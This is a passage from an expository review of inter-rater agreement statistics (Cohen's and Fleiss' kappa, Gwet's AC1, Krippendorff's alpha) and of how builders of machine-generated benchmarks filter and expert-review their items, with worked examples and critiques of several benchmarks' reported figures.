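Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives this from a model in which reviewers know the right verdict on some items and guess on the rest, accepting or rejecting with equal probability. When at least one reviewer is guessing, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly their verdicts are split between accept and reject. The estimate is 4m(1 − m), and the chance term is half of that. The estimate is 1 when reviewers accept half the items and close to 0 when they accept nearly all of them.

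### More reviewers, missing ratings and grades

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more reviewers. For each item, it takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If two of three reviewers accept an item, one pair out of three agrees, so the item scores 1/3. In general, if n reviewers judge an item and nⱼ of them choose verdict j:

item agreement = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Pₒ is the share of reviewer pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all verdicts that fall in category j. Suppose three reviewers judge 100 items. All three accept 90 items, and all three reject two. Six other items get one rejection each, and the last two get two each. Pₒ is then 94.7%, chance agreement is 89.9%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47.

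Gwet points out that Fleiss' kappa extends the older Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa as its name suggests. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each reviewer's own acceptance rate, while Scott's pi uses a pooled rate. When one reviewer is stricter than the other, the two coefficients differ, though usually not by much.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It compares the disagreement that reviewers show, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

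alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha works when some reviewers skip some items, as often happens when a builder splits a large pile among many experts. It also works for grades, because the builder can choose how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing coefficients, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two reviewers and complete data. Alpha is closer to Scott's pi, since it pools the reviewers' verdicts to estimate chance agreement.

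| Coefficient | Reviewers | Missing ratings | Graded scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | Uses only shared items | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number per item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| AC1 | Two or more | Yes | A variant, AC2 |
| PABAK | Two in its usual form | No | No |

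### Why a good filter lowers kappa

Suppose two reviewers judge 200 items that have passed a filter:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 188 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 5 | 2 |

The two reviewers agree on 190 of 200 items, or 95%. Each accepts 96.5% of the items, so by chance they would agree on 93.2%. Their actual agreement is 1.8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 6.8, so kappa is 0.26. If they had accepted 95 items together, rejected 95 together and disagreed on the same ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.90.

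| Verdicts on 200 items | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept 188, both reject 2 | 95% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Both accept 95, both reject 95 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence paradox. It is a particular problem in two-stage review because the filter is meant to make flaws rare among the items that experts read, so a better filter makes the experts' verdicts more lopsided.

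Gwet's analysis shows how large the effect is. Suppose both reviewers judge a share s of items correctly, whether the items are flawed or sound, and make their mistakes independently. If u is the share of flawed items in the pile:

Pₒ = s² + (1 − s)²

kappa = (2s − 1)²u(1 − u) / [(2s − 1)²u(1 − u) + (1 − Pₒ)/2]

Raw agreement does not depend on u at all, but kappa does. Here are the results for two reviewers with 90% accuracy, using the flaw rates from the running example in the previous section:

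| What they review | Flaw rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | 59% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| All generated items | 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Passed items | 4.2% | 82% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. If a better filter cut the flaw rate among passed items to 1%, their kappa would fall to 0.07. A builder therefore can't compare kappas from different piles, or treat a low value as proof that the experts were careless. AC1 has the opposite problem and rises as the flaw rate falls.

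Kappa and AC1 can differ widely even when the skew isn't extreme. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work. In a second round of labelling, they agreed on 74.2% of the episodes for one of the three questions, and each answered "yes" at least 69% of the time. Kappa was 0.306 and AC1 was 0.595. The researchers had decided before the study to report both, so they could not choose the more flattering one afterwards.

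### Does AC1 repair kappa or hide weak reviewing?

Gwet's case for AC1 begins with two raters who classify 125 people. Both rate 118 people "positive" and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which would mean the raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance. Gwet considers this absurd and expects such raters to count as highly reliable. Gwet's formula gives an AC1 of 0.94. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is the better coefficient.

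*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reflects this view. Pairs of scientists independently judged 908 comments from reviews of research papers, including whether each comment was correct. Because most verdicts fell into the same category, the study uses AC1 as its main coefficient and reports kappa and raw agreement beside it.

The raters' agreement in Gwet's example looks worse if "negative" means "this item is flawed". One rater gave two negative verdicts and the other gave five, but no person received one from both. If they had been reviewing test questions, they would not have agreed on a single flawed item. A coefficient near zero reflects this better than one of 0.94.

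Much of the dispute is about how a careless reviewer behaves. In Gwet's model, reviewers who don't know the answer choose either option with equal probability, so a large majority of acceptances is evidence that reviewers rarely guessed. But a careless reviewer of filtered items is more likely to accept nearly everything, which takes the least effort and is usually right. Suppose two reviewers each reject 3.5% of items at random without reading any of them. They agree 93% of the time. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but PABAK is 0.86 and AC1 is 0.93, only slightly below the 0.95 of the reviewers in the example. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes a related limit: AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify at random.

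Kappa gives lower values. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harms from AI, kappa was exactly 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had given every instance the same label. This always happens when one reviewer accepts everything and the other doesn't, since raw agreement then equals chance agreement. The study attributes the low values to the kappa paradox and prefers AC1, which is reasonable if nearly all the instances were correct. But an annotator who never rejects anything hasn't shown they can spot an error, so a kappa of zero is also fair.

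For filtered items, the critics of AC1 and PABAK have the better argument. The builder pays experts to find the few remaining flaws, but these two coefficients mostly reflect agreement on the many items without flaws. Kappa isn't a good measure of skill either, because it also depends on how many flaws there were to find.

A simpler and often more useful figure is the share of one reviewer's rejections that the other also made. In the 200-item example, each reviewer rejected seven items, and only two of those were rejected by both. If every rejection was right and the reviewers missed flaws independently, each caught about 29% of the flaws. The 200 items would then contain about 24 flawed ones, and both reviewers would have missed half of them. If instead the ten disputed items were all sound, the reviewers may have caught every flaw and occasionally been too strict. Someone has to examine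 the disputed items to tell these cases apart, because any agreement coefficient would be the same in both.

AC1 can be hard to interpret on its own, as it is for *DBench-Bio*, a benchmark of questions that a model wrote from recent biology abstracts. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts assess 200 question-answer pairs. AC1 was 0.98 for relevance to the field, 0.93 for clarity and 0.99 for whether the question addressed the abstract's main finding. It was 0.78 for a separate task, grading models' answers. The results table gives neither kappa nor raw agreement.

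Two pairs of reviewers can have the same AC1 even if only one pair has shown that it can agree on which items are bad. Suppose two reviewers both accept 196 of 200 items and disagree on the other four, each rejecting two. Their AC1 is 0.98 and their kappa is −0.01. If they instead both accept 150, both reject 47 and disagree on three, their AC1 is still 0.98, but their kappa is 0.96. The reviewers in the first case never reject the same item, so their high AC1 shows only that they both like most of the items.

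Yang and colleagues describe their values, all above 0.6, as substantial agreement. That label matches Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 aren't comparable and that the kappa labels are inappropriate for AC1. On this scale, the reviewers in the 200-item example have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

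### Agreement on accepting, answering and editing

Reviewers can agree that an item belongs in the benchmark but disagree about its answer or how to improve it, so a builder should report agreement on each of these judgments separately.

*OData-Proc*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether a system can find the right business software services for a request such as creating a purchase order and then recording the delivery. Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, used software to generate 251 candidate requests, each with suggested labels for the services it needed. Two annotators, a human author and Claude, then accepted, revised or rejected every candidate.

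| | Accepted | Revised | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 94 | 156 | 1 |
| Claude | 100 | 149 | 2 |

The author and Claude agreed on whether to keep 250 of the 251 candidates (99.6%), but kappa was only 0.665. Khan and Farea explain that kappa was low because the two reviewers kept almost every candidate. The totals imply that both rejected one candidate and Claude alone rejected another. If Claude had kept that second candidate, kappa would have been 1. If Claude had instead rejected two candidates that the author kept, and kept the one that the author rejected, kappa would have fallen just below zero, though raw agreement would still have been 98.8%. Because kappa depends on only three rejections here, it is very weak evidence of how well the two can identify bad items.

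The annotators agreed on all 415 labels for the candidates that both kept, a kappa of 1.000. However, both had seen the suggested labels, which can shift reviewers' judgments, and if both left a wrong suggestion in place, that would count as agreement. Khan and Farea acknowledge that the figure measures agreement on corrections rather than independent labelling, and that it overstates how independent the labels are.

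A more informative test is to have reviewers answer each item without seeing the key. If the correct options are spread evenly over four positions, two reviewers who guess at random agree 25% of the time. Agreement on 90 of 100 items then gives a kappa of about 0.87. A good filter doesn't skew the answers, because it doesn't make option C more common than option B. The test doesn't identify items that have a correct key but are trivial or irrelevant, so the builder still needs experts to judge whether to accept them.

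Khan and Farea give no agreement figure for edits, although each annotator revised more than half of the candidates. When the annotators' accepted wordings differed, the researchers kept the more natural one. Judging from the totals alone, the annotators could have given the same three-way verdict on anywhere from 56 to 244 candidates.

Edits are harder to compare because two people can fix the same problem with different words. A builder can at least report how often both reviewers thought an item needed revision and how often their revised versions had the same answer. If reviewers mark the faulty words, the builder can also measure how much the marked passages overlap. James describes a common method in which one person's passages serve as the reference for calculating the other's precision and recall.

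### How a filter can raise kappa

Filtering can also raise kappa. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that estimate which claims in a model's answer are false. People wrote the questions and models wrote the answers, so the annotators judged claims rather than test items. The researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, label every claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect. They kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, which left 4,873 answers (75.6%).

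Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.797 on 511 claims before this filtering and 0.922 on a new sample of 865 claims after it. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the filter had removed ambiguous answers. This is the most likely explanation, so the higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators had become more careful. The removed answers were also longer, averaging 5.3 claims instead of 4.3.

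The filter didn't sharply lower kappa here, because it removed disputed claims rather than false ones. About 60% of the remaining answers still had at least one false claim, and on average about half the claims in those answers were false, so the annotators still had many true and false claims to judge. Removing disputed cases in this way can raise kappa, whereas a filter for flawed test items lowers it by removing one of the two classes.

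The higher kappa, 0.922, applies only to the answers left after filtering. A builder who quotes it should also report that the filter removed a quarter of the answers, since those were probably the hardest to judge. The filter also would not have removed a claim that both models mislabelled in the same way. The two human annotators agreed with each other more than either agreed with the models' labels (kappas of 0.821 and 0.848), so some of the models' shared labels may be wrong. However, Dentan and colleagues found that remaining disagreements often arose when the Wikipedia page supplied with the question lacked the necessary information, which the human annotators could look for on other pages.

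### Agreement before adjudication, and agreement on a mistake

Builders should calculate agreement from the reviewers' independent verdicts, before anyone discusses or settles the disputed items. Adjudication gives every item one final verdict, so agreement calculated afterwards will be 100% or close to it. In the 200-item example, kappa would rise from 0.26 to 1 even though neither reviewer had improved. Khan and Farea calculated agreement before discussing the one disputed candidate, which they then dropped as unanswerable. *Move Fast and Mend Things* also reports agreement from before its annotators resolved their differences by consensus.

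Repeating the exercise until agreement looks high causes a similar problem. After a discussion, reviewers may agree because they now understand the criteria or because they remember each other's verdicts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, annotators working independently and blind in the first round agreed on only 65.0% of episodes for the question described above. The study reports both this figure and the 74.2% from the later round, and the researchers did not keep running rounds to reach a target.

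Even agreement between independent reviewers doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. If each reviewer is right with probability s, their raw agreement is s² + (1 − s)², so two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, as do two who are each wrong 90% of the time. Experts are rarely wrong that often, but they can be on a particular kind of item. For example, two specialists who learned the same outdated rule will both accept an answer key that follows it. Two reviewers who accept every item also agree completely, but they don't catch any flawed items.

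James makes the same distinction between reliability (whether reviewers are consistent) and validity (whether they are measuring the right thing). Narrow guidelines can produce high agreement by instructing reviewers to ignore difficult problems. Low agreement can mean that an item is ambiguous, which is useful for the builder to know. To check whether the experts are right, the builder needs evidence other than their verdicts, such as a proof, a calculation or a set of items with known flaws.

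### Intervals and the full table

Kappa is also very imprecise when rejections are rare. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected earlier standard error formulas that tended to make intervals too wide. By their formula, the kappa of 0.26 in the 200-item example has a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.58, so the reviewers' agreement might be no better than chance, or it might be moderately good. With balanced verdicts on the same number of items, the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96.

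AC1 has a much narrower interval for the skewed verdicts, about 0.91 to 0.98. This precision is of limited use, because AC1 is close to raw agreement here and the 188 shared acceptances largely determine both. All these intervals assume items are independent. If many items come from the same source document, the true uncertainty is larger.

A builder can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the full table of verdicts. Suppose the two reviewers still accept 188 items together and reject two together, but only reviewer B rejects the ten disputed items. Reviewer B then rejects 12 items in total and reviewer A only two. Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 stay the same, and kappa moves only from 0.26 to 0.27, but the table shows that reviewer B rejected six times as many items as reviewer A.

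When two reviewers can only accept or reject, the table of their paired decisions has only four numbers. If they can also revise items, it has nine. With such a table, Khan and Farea's readers would know how often the two annotators agreed that a candidate needed editing. Readers can also calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer from the table. A coefficient alone, such as LG-Bench's kappa of 0.86, doesn't show how many items the reviewers rejected or whether they rejected the same ones.

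## What benchmark builders report about their pipelines

Researchers who publish a machine-written benchmark usually report how many items they generated, removed and released. These counts are the most common evidence about two-stage pipelines. They are observational, since each builder ran one pipeline on one set of items and chose which numbers to publish.

The records of eight projects, including LG-Bench, TSNBench and AIBench, show how much the pipelines differ. *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate skills of systems that search the web in several steps before answering. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) turned findings from published cell biology into questions for AI research assistants. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected requests for web pages and browser games, and *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026)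 generated questions about measurements over time, such as server traffic. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that turns any collection of documents into a test, with no expert stage.

| Benchmark | Starting items | Model or software screen | What people read | Removed by people | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG-Bench | 13,250 | Three models removed 2,653 | 4,153 of the 10,597 left | 397 | 10,200 |
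| TSNBench | 1,326 | None | Everything | 387 | 939 |
| HeurekaBench | 220 candidate findings | Removed easy questions | All findings, then the remaining questions | 179 findings | 100 questions |
| RAGCap-Bench | Not given | Difficulty filter removed 70–85%, format filter 10–15% | Everything left | Not given | 255 |
| AIBench | Not given | Two rounds of model answers | Everything left | Not given | 5,704 |
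| Cookie-Bench | 1,000 | Reject, accept or route on seven criteria | Everything not rejected | Not given | 1,000 |
| TS-Skill | Not given | Models compared two answers to each question | Flagged items, 14.3% of candidates | Not given | 3,000 |
| YourBench | Not given | Checked quotations, merged duplicates | Nothing before release | None | Over 150,000 |

Only LG-Bench, TSNBench and HeurekaBench report a figure for the questions that human reviewers removed, although this is the most direct evidence of what a generator or a screening model gets wrong.

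### The unread items in LG-Bench

LG-Bench first screened its questions with a committee of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3. Each model scored every question on its wording, answer options, agreement with the source paper and suitability for a test. The committee rejected 2,653 questions, or 20%, by vote. Four life scientists with PhDs then read 4,153 of the remaining questions and removed 397.

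They did not read the other 6,444 questions, which make up 63% of the released benchmark. Sun and colleagues still describe the benchmark's more than 10,000 questions as "expert-reviewed".

Sun and colleagues report that experts read 4,153 questions and rejected 397, but they don't separate the flagged questions from the randomly sampled ones. Readers therefore can't work out the sample's flaw rate, which they would need to estimate how many of the unread questions are flawed. Suppose the experts read 3,153 flagged questions and 1,000 sampled ones. The published totals would fit whether 20 or 90 of the rejected questions came from the sample. If 20 did, the sample's flaw rate was 2%, and about 130 of the unread questions are flawed. If 90 did, the rate was 9%, and about 580 are flawed.

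The experts rejected 9.6% of all the questions they read. If flagged questions were at least as likely to be bad as sampled ones, the rejection rate in the sample was at most 9.6%. At that rate, the experts would have rejected at most about 620 of the unread questions, or 6% of the benchmark.

Most of those would probably be trivial or unsuitable rather than wrong. The experts found logical or factual errors in only 47 of the questions they read, or 1.1%. At that rate, the unread questions contain about 73 more. These are far too few to explain the 9% of questions that GPT-5, the best model tested, got wrong. The estimate assumes the experts noticed every error in what they read.

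### Does a low error count prove that the committee worked?

Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,653 rejected questions had factual errors, so the committee's recall is unknown. The 47 errors alone are therefore not enough to support their conclusion that the committee was "highly effective" at removing factual mistakes.

Suppose the committee removed 450 questions with factual errors and missed the 47 that the experts found. Its recall would be 91%, or 79% if the unread questions include another 73 with errors. If the generator rarely made factual errors and the committee removed only ten questions that had them, its recall would be at most 18%. The experts would find 47 errors in either case. Sun and colleagues could have distinguished the two cases by having the experts check a random sample of questions before the committee saw them, or a sample of the ones it rejected.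 Checking the rejected questions would also have shown how many good ones the committee discarded.

On relevance, the committee's instructions asked whether each question tested meaningful knowledge rather than trivial details, yet the experts later rejected 214 questions for dwelling on trivial details. The models had the right criterion but applied it differently from the experts. The instructions gave author names and dataset names as examples of trivia, and these are much easier to recognise than a trivial question about a real experimental result.

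The experts did not work independently of the committee either, because the models attached their reasons and the relevant source material to each judgment. This presumably saved time, but it may also have swayed the experts. Their kappa of 0.86, with a rejection rate of about 10%, implies that any two of them agreed on roughly 98% of questions. That is very high for a judgment as debatable as whether a detail is trivial, and reading the same model comments may have raised it.

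### When people check everything that is left

TSNBench had no model screen, so its results offer a rare look at unfiltered generator output. The five experts, three senior professors and two postdoctoral researchers, removed 29% of the 1,326 questions and revised another 185. The 29% includes irrelevant questions and those on which the experts reached no consensus, so it isn't an error rate. If all the revised questions stayed in the benchmark, 57% of the originals were usable as written. Debnath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as generators, and today's best models may well do better.

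HeurekaBench's reviewers started work before models wrote any questions. Models first extracted ten candidate findings from each of 22 papers in *Nature* and *Cell*, and wrote code to reproduce each finding from the paper's data. Reviewers ran the code, fixed small problems and kept a finding only if the output matched the published result. Of the 220 findings, 41 passed, from 13 of the papers. Models then wrote questions about these findings. An automatic filter removed questions that models could answer from memory, and reviewers removed duplicates, hallucinations and questions about parts of a finding that the code hadn't confirmed.

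This supports an answer key more strongly than an expert's approval does, because it shows that the answer follows from the data. It also rejects a lot of good material. Panigrahi and colleagues say that more of the findings might have passed with more information. Some failed only because the model writing the code had invented the output of a specialised tool. The researchers used such findings for a separate set of 12 questions about tool use, so those answers rest only on the published papers.

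Running the code doesn't check whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are actually wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that some options marked as incorrect may be scientifically plausible, so they report precision and recall alongside accuracy.

To build RAGCap-Bench, Lin and colleagues had several models answer each question and discarded every question on which all the models chose the same option. This difficulty filter removed 70% to 85% of the questions from each dataset. A partly manual check for formatting and ambiguity removed another 10% to 15%. Three language-processing specialists then answered all the remaining questions, and their majority vote determined the answer key.

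Unlike other difficulty filters, one that keeps only questions on which models disagree doesn't tend to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because it doesn't use the keys. If every model correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, the models agree and the filter removes the question. But the filter probably collects ambiguous questions. It also removes questions on which every model makes the same mistake, which are some of the most useful in a hard benchmark.

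The specialists often disagreed as well. Many questions have several correct options, so Lin and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of options that two people both chose by the number that either chose. If one person picks A and B and another picks A, B and C, the result is 2/3. The average agreement was 0.78. Some of the disagreement may arise because the filter tends to keep ambiguous questions, but the discarded questions have no agreement figure for comparison.

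In AIBench, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and answered them in the first round of screening, so it could repeat its own misreadings of a diagram. The experts who reviewed the remaining questions could still catch these misreadings. They also made easy questions harder and added new ones that had not been through either model screen.

Liao and colleagues later ran a test that could help find the remaining flaws, in which another model, Qwen3-VL, answered the finished questions using the papers' original human-drawn diagrams. Its answers matched the key on 79% to 83% of questions in three categories, but on only 58% of those about how components connect. Liao and colleagues suggest that this score is lower because human authors leave out parts that readers in the field would take for granted. Qwen3-VL may also have misread the arrows, or the questions may be faulty. An expert could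 determine the cause by reviewing the questions where the model's answer differed from the key.

### Reject, accept or route

Cookie-Bench's builders used a three-way routing rule, but their benchmark is only partly comparable because most of its requests were not written by a model. Real users made 514 of the 1,000 requests, and Yang and colleagues describe the other 486 as "crowd-synthesized" through role-play.

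A model judged each request on seven criteria. The rule was:

- reject the request if it is unsafe, exposes private information, can't run in an ordinary browser or contradicts itself
- accept it if it passes all seven criteria
- send it to an expert if its only faults are an unclear aim, the wrong kind of task or a dependence on outside services

The route depends on the type of fault, so the builder doesn't need a reliable estimate of how likely an item is to be flawed. The division also makes sense because missing an unsafe request or a private detail could do harm, while an unclear aim is a matter of degree and often easy to fix.

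Experts made the final decision on every request that the model had not rejected, including those it had marked "accept", and checked each request's difficulty and category. They also re-examined a sample of the model's acceptances and rejections, and could overrule them. An audit like this can measure both the flaws a filter misses and the good items it discards. Yang and colleagues don't publish the audit's results or the number of requests that took each route.

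Yang and colleagues' description of the rejections also conflicts with the rule. They list vague aims and dependence on outside services among the main causes of automatic rejection, but the rule sends requests with these faults to experts. Removing duplicates cut the 1,000 candidates to 964, yet the finished benchmark has 1,000 requests. They attribute the difference to adjustments during expert review and to duplicates that they kept on purpose as controls. Readers can't calculate a meaningful rejection rate from these numbers.

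### Does a stronger generator save expert time?

TS-Skill sent only flagged items to human reviewers. For most items, a vision model answered the question from a chart without seeing the proposed answer, and another model compared the two answers. If the answers clearly contradicted each other, a reviewer accepted, corrected or discarded the item.

Wang and colleagues ran this pipeline with three sets of models. It flagged 41.6% of candidates with Qwen3-8B and a small vision model, 16.7% with GPT-5.4-mini, and 14.3% with GPT-5.4. For 10,000 candidates, reviewers would read 1,430 items with GPT-5.4, compared with 4,160 with the Qwen3-8B set. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger generators produce better candidates, leaving people less to correct.

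This is plausible, but they changed the screening models along with the generator, and either change can alter the share of items flagged. Two invented cases both give 14.3%:

| | Flaw rate | Recall | False-flag rate | Share flagged | Flaws among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better generator | 10% | 80% | 7% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Screen shares the generator's mistakes | 25% | 50% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 14.6% |

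Both cases save the same amount of work, but the second leaves six times as many flaws among the items nobody reads.

Wang and colleagues also collected ratings that help tell these cases apart. Ten people with experience in time-series research rated 100 items that had passed automatic screening, about 33 from each set of models, without knowing which models had produced them. Six to ten people rated each item. At least 80% of the raters found the question acceptable or partly acceptable for 29 of the 33 Qwen items and 33 of the 34 GPT-5.4 items. The answers improved less from Qwen to GPT-5.4, reaching the same level of approval on 26 of 33 items for Qwen, 23 of 33 for GPT-5.4-mini and 28 of 34 for GPT-5.4.

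The published tables of paired votes show a similar result. Raters voted to reject Qwen's answers about 14% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini's 13% and GPT-5.4's 11%. In normal use, no reviewer would have seen these answers. The strongest models cut the reviewers' workload by two thirds, but their unreviewed answers were only slightly better, and with so few items the difference could easily be chance.

A builder could test the generator's effect by changing only the generator and keeping the screening models fixed. Until someone does, 41.6% and 14.3% are best read as the workloads of two complete pipelines.

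Using one model for several jobs creates a further problem if the builder also tests that model on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues excluded standalone GPT-5.4 from their comparison because it had written, screened and scored the items, but included a GPT-5.4 agent with analysis tools. Sun and colleagues tested all three members of their committee on the questions the committee had approved.

### The case for skipping expert review

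Expert review is slow and expensive, and Shashidhar and colleagues offer good evidence that some users can skip it. In their YourBench pipeline, several models write questions and answers from a document and quote the passages that support each answer. A program checks that the quotations closely match the document and merges near-duplicate questions.

Shashidhar and colleagues tested the method by imitating seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. For each subject, the software wrote new questions from a few Wikipedia pages in under five minutes and for less than $2. Averaged over the subjects, models' scores on the new questions ranked them in the same order as their scores on the original questions.

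The whole replication cost less than $15, which would buy very little of an expert's time. An accurate ranking may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of several models is best overall. A cheap test also has advantages over a carefully reviewed one, because a company can build it from its own documents and replace it whenever the questions leak into training data.

In a separate check, twenty trained annotators judged 2,000 questions that the software had generated from recent documents, and three of them rated each question. On average, about 85% were valid, meaning they were clear, sensible and answerable from the source, with a citation that supported the answer. The other 15% or so failed even though they had passed the automatic checks.

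Choosing the generator that produces the most valid questions can result in a test that covers less of the subject. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions had little variety and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B generated the most varied questions, but a somewhat smaller share of them were valid.

### Why the right order doesn't mean the right scores

A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. It stays at 1.00 if every score is ten points too low, or if the gaps between models shrink by half. Suppose 15% of a benchmark's items are flawed, and every model matches the key on a quarter of them:

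| Model | Score on sound items | Score on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80.3% |
| B | 80% | 71.8% |
| C | 70% | 63.3% |

The ranking is correct, but every score is off by 7 to 10 points. This matters to anyone who needs to know how often a model is right, such as a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use. It also matters when scores are high. The best model scored 95% on TSNBench's multiple-choice questions, and at that level a few flawed items can account for most of the "errors".

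Models scored lower on the YourBench questions than on the MMLU originals. Shashidhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the new questions are harder, but flawed questions could also lower the scores. Experts could separate the two explanations by reading the questions that the best models failed.

The perfect correlation also depends on averaging. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. This is a concern because people would mainly use such software to test models on one specialised subject. The rankings within subjects could still be correct, though. If the new astronomy questions were much harder than the originals and the new anatomy questions were not, the pooled correlation would fall even if the models were ranked correctly within every subject. Checking those rankings would require the correlation within each subject.

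It is also unclear what the perfect correlation measures. Shashidhar and colleagues describe eight models and seven subjects, which gives the 56 combinations, but they calculated the correlation of the models' averages from only seven data points. Either they left out one model, or the averages are for subjects.

Even a correct ranking of these models wouldn't guarantee a correct ranking of others. A rough test can rank models of very different ability, but ranking two models of similar ability takes a more accurate test, especially if one of them makes the same mistakes as the generator.

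### What removal counts cannot show

TSNBench's experts removed 29% of the questions they read and LG-Bench's removed 9.6%, but these rates don't show whether LG-Bench had better questions or TSNBench had stricter experts. The two groups also read different sets of questions. TSNBench's experts read everything the generators wrote, while LG-Bench's read a mixture of flagged and sampled items after the committee had already removed a fifth of the questions.

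A removal rate doesn't show how many flaws remain either. Suppose 30% of TSNBench's original questions were flawed, and the experts caught 90% of those and wrongly rejected 3% of the good ones. They would have removed 29% of the questions and left a benchmark with 4% flawed items. If half the questions were flawed and the experts caught only 55% of those, again wrongly rejecting 3% of the good ones, they would also have removed 29%, but 32% of the remaining items would be flawed. The counts don't rule out the second case, though it is unlikely with such experienced reviewers.

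Builders can also present almost any removal rate as a good result. Lin and colleagues discarded most of their questions and describe the rest as a small, high-quality set. Sun and colleagues report that their experts found few factual errors, and they credit the committee. Both may be right, but many removals can also result from a poor generator, and reviewers may find few errors because they were inattentive. Pipelines that failed completely are also less likely to be published, so the published reports probably make such pipelines look more successful than they are.

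The counts also can't show whether expert review changed the conclusions drawn from the benchmark. To find out, the builder would have to score the same models on the items before and after review. If neither the scores nor the ranking changed, the experts' time might have been better spent elsewhere. If removing a few hundred items reversed the order of the top two models, that would be a much better argument for expert review than the number of items removed.

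## Tests of screening models against expert judgment

To measure how many flaws a filter misses and how many good items it throws away, people have to judge both the items it passed and the items it rejected. Few studies do this, and most of those that do are small.

### RARE's two filters

Cho and Lee built tests of document search from financial reports, legal codes and patents. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, split the documents into single facts and discarded those that were incomplete, trivial or only about the document's layout. The larger GPT-5 then combined between one and four facts into a question and wrote ten versions of it. GPT-5 Nano checked every version against five separate criteria and rejected it if it failed any one:

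- the question makes sense to someone who can't see the document
- it gives away no part of the answer
- it requires all of the chosen facts and no others
- it is clear
- the facts are enough for one clear answer

In every field, at least 92% of questions passed each of the checks for clarity and sufficient facts. Most rejected questions leaked part of the answer, relied on the document or needed the wrong set of facts. Among patent questions that combined four facts, only 52% passed the check for leaks.

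Cho and Lee separate the criteria because they find that a model gives unstable results when it judges several at once. Their evidence comes from having GPT-5 Nano rank the sentences of 100 Wikipedia passages, not from having it pass or fail questions. Sentences that people had marked as evidence ranked higher with separate prompts than with one joint prompt (0.463 against 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1).

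To test the filters, eight language-processing researchers judged 240 facts and 240 questions by the same criteria the model used. Half of each set had passed the filter and half had failed.

| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and people found a flaw | 69 | 61 |
| Flagged, but people found it sound | 51 | 59 |
| Passed, but people found a flaw | 8 | 12 |
| Passed, and people found it sound | 112 | 108 |
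| Precision | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Recall in the sample | 89.6% | 83.6% |
| Flawed share of passed items | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Recall if the filter flagged 20% of items | 68% | 56% |
| Recall at the filter's real flag rate | 87% | at least 85% |

Each researcher judged 60 items, so most items had only one reader, and the group discussed about 17. The researchers were not accountants, lawyers or patent examiners, and they used the same rubric as the model. The figures therefore measure how well the filter applies RARE's criteria, under which a question could count as sound even if no patent examiner would care about it.

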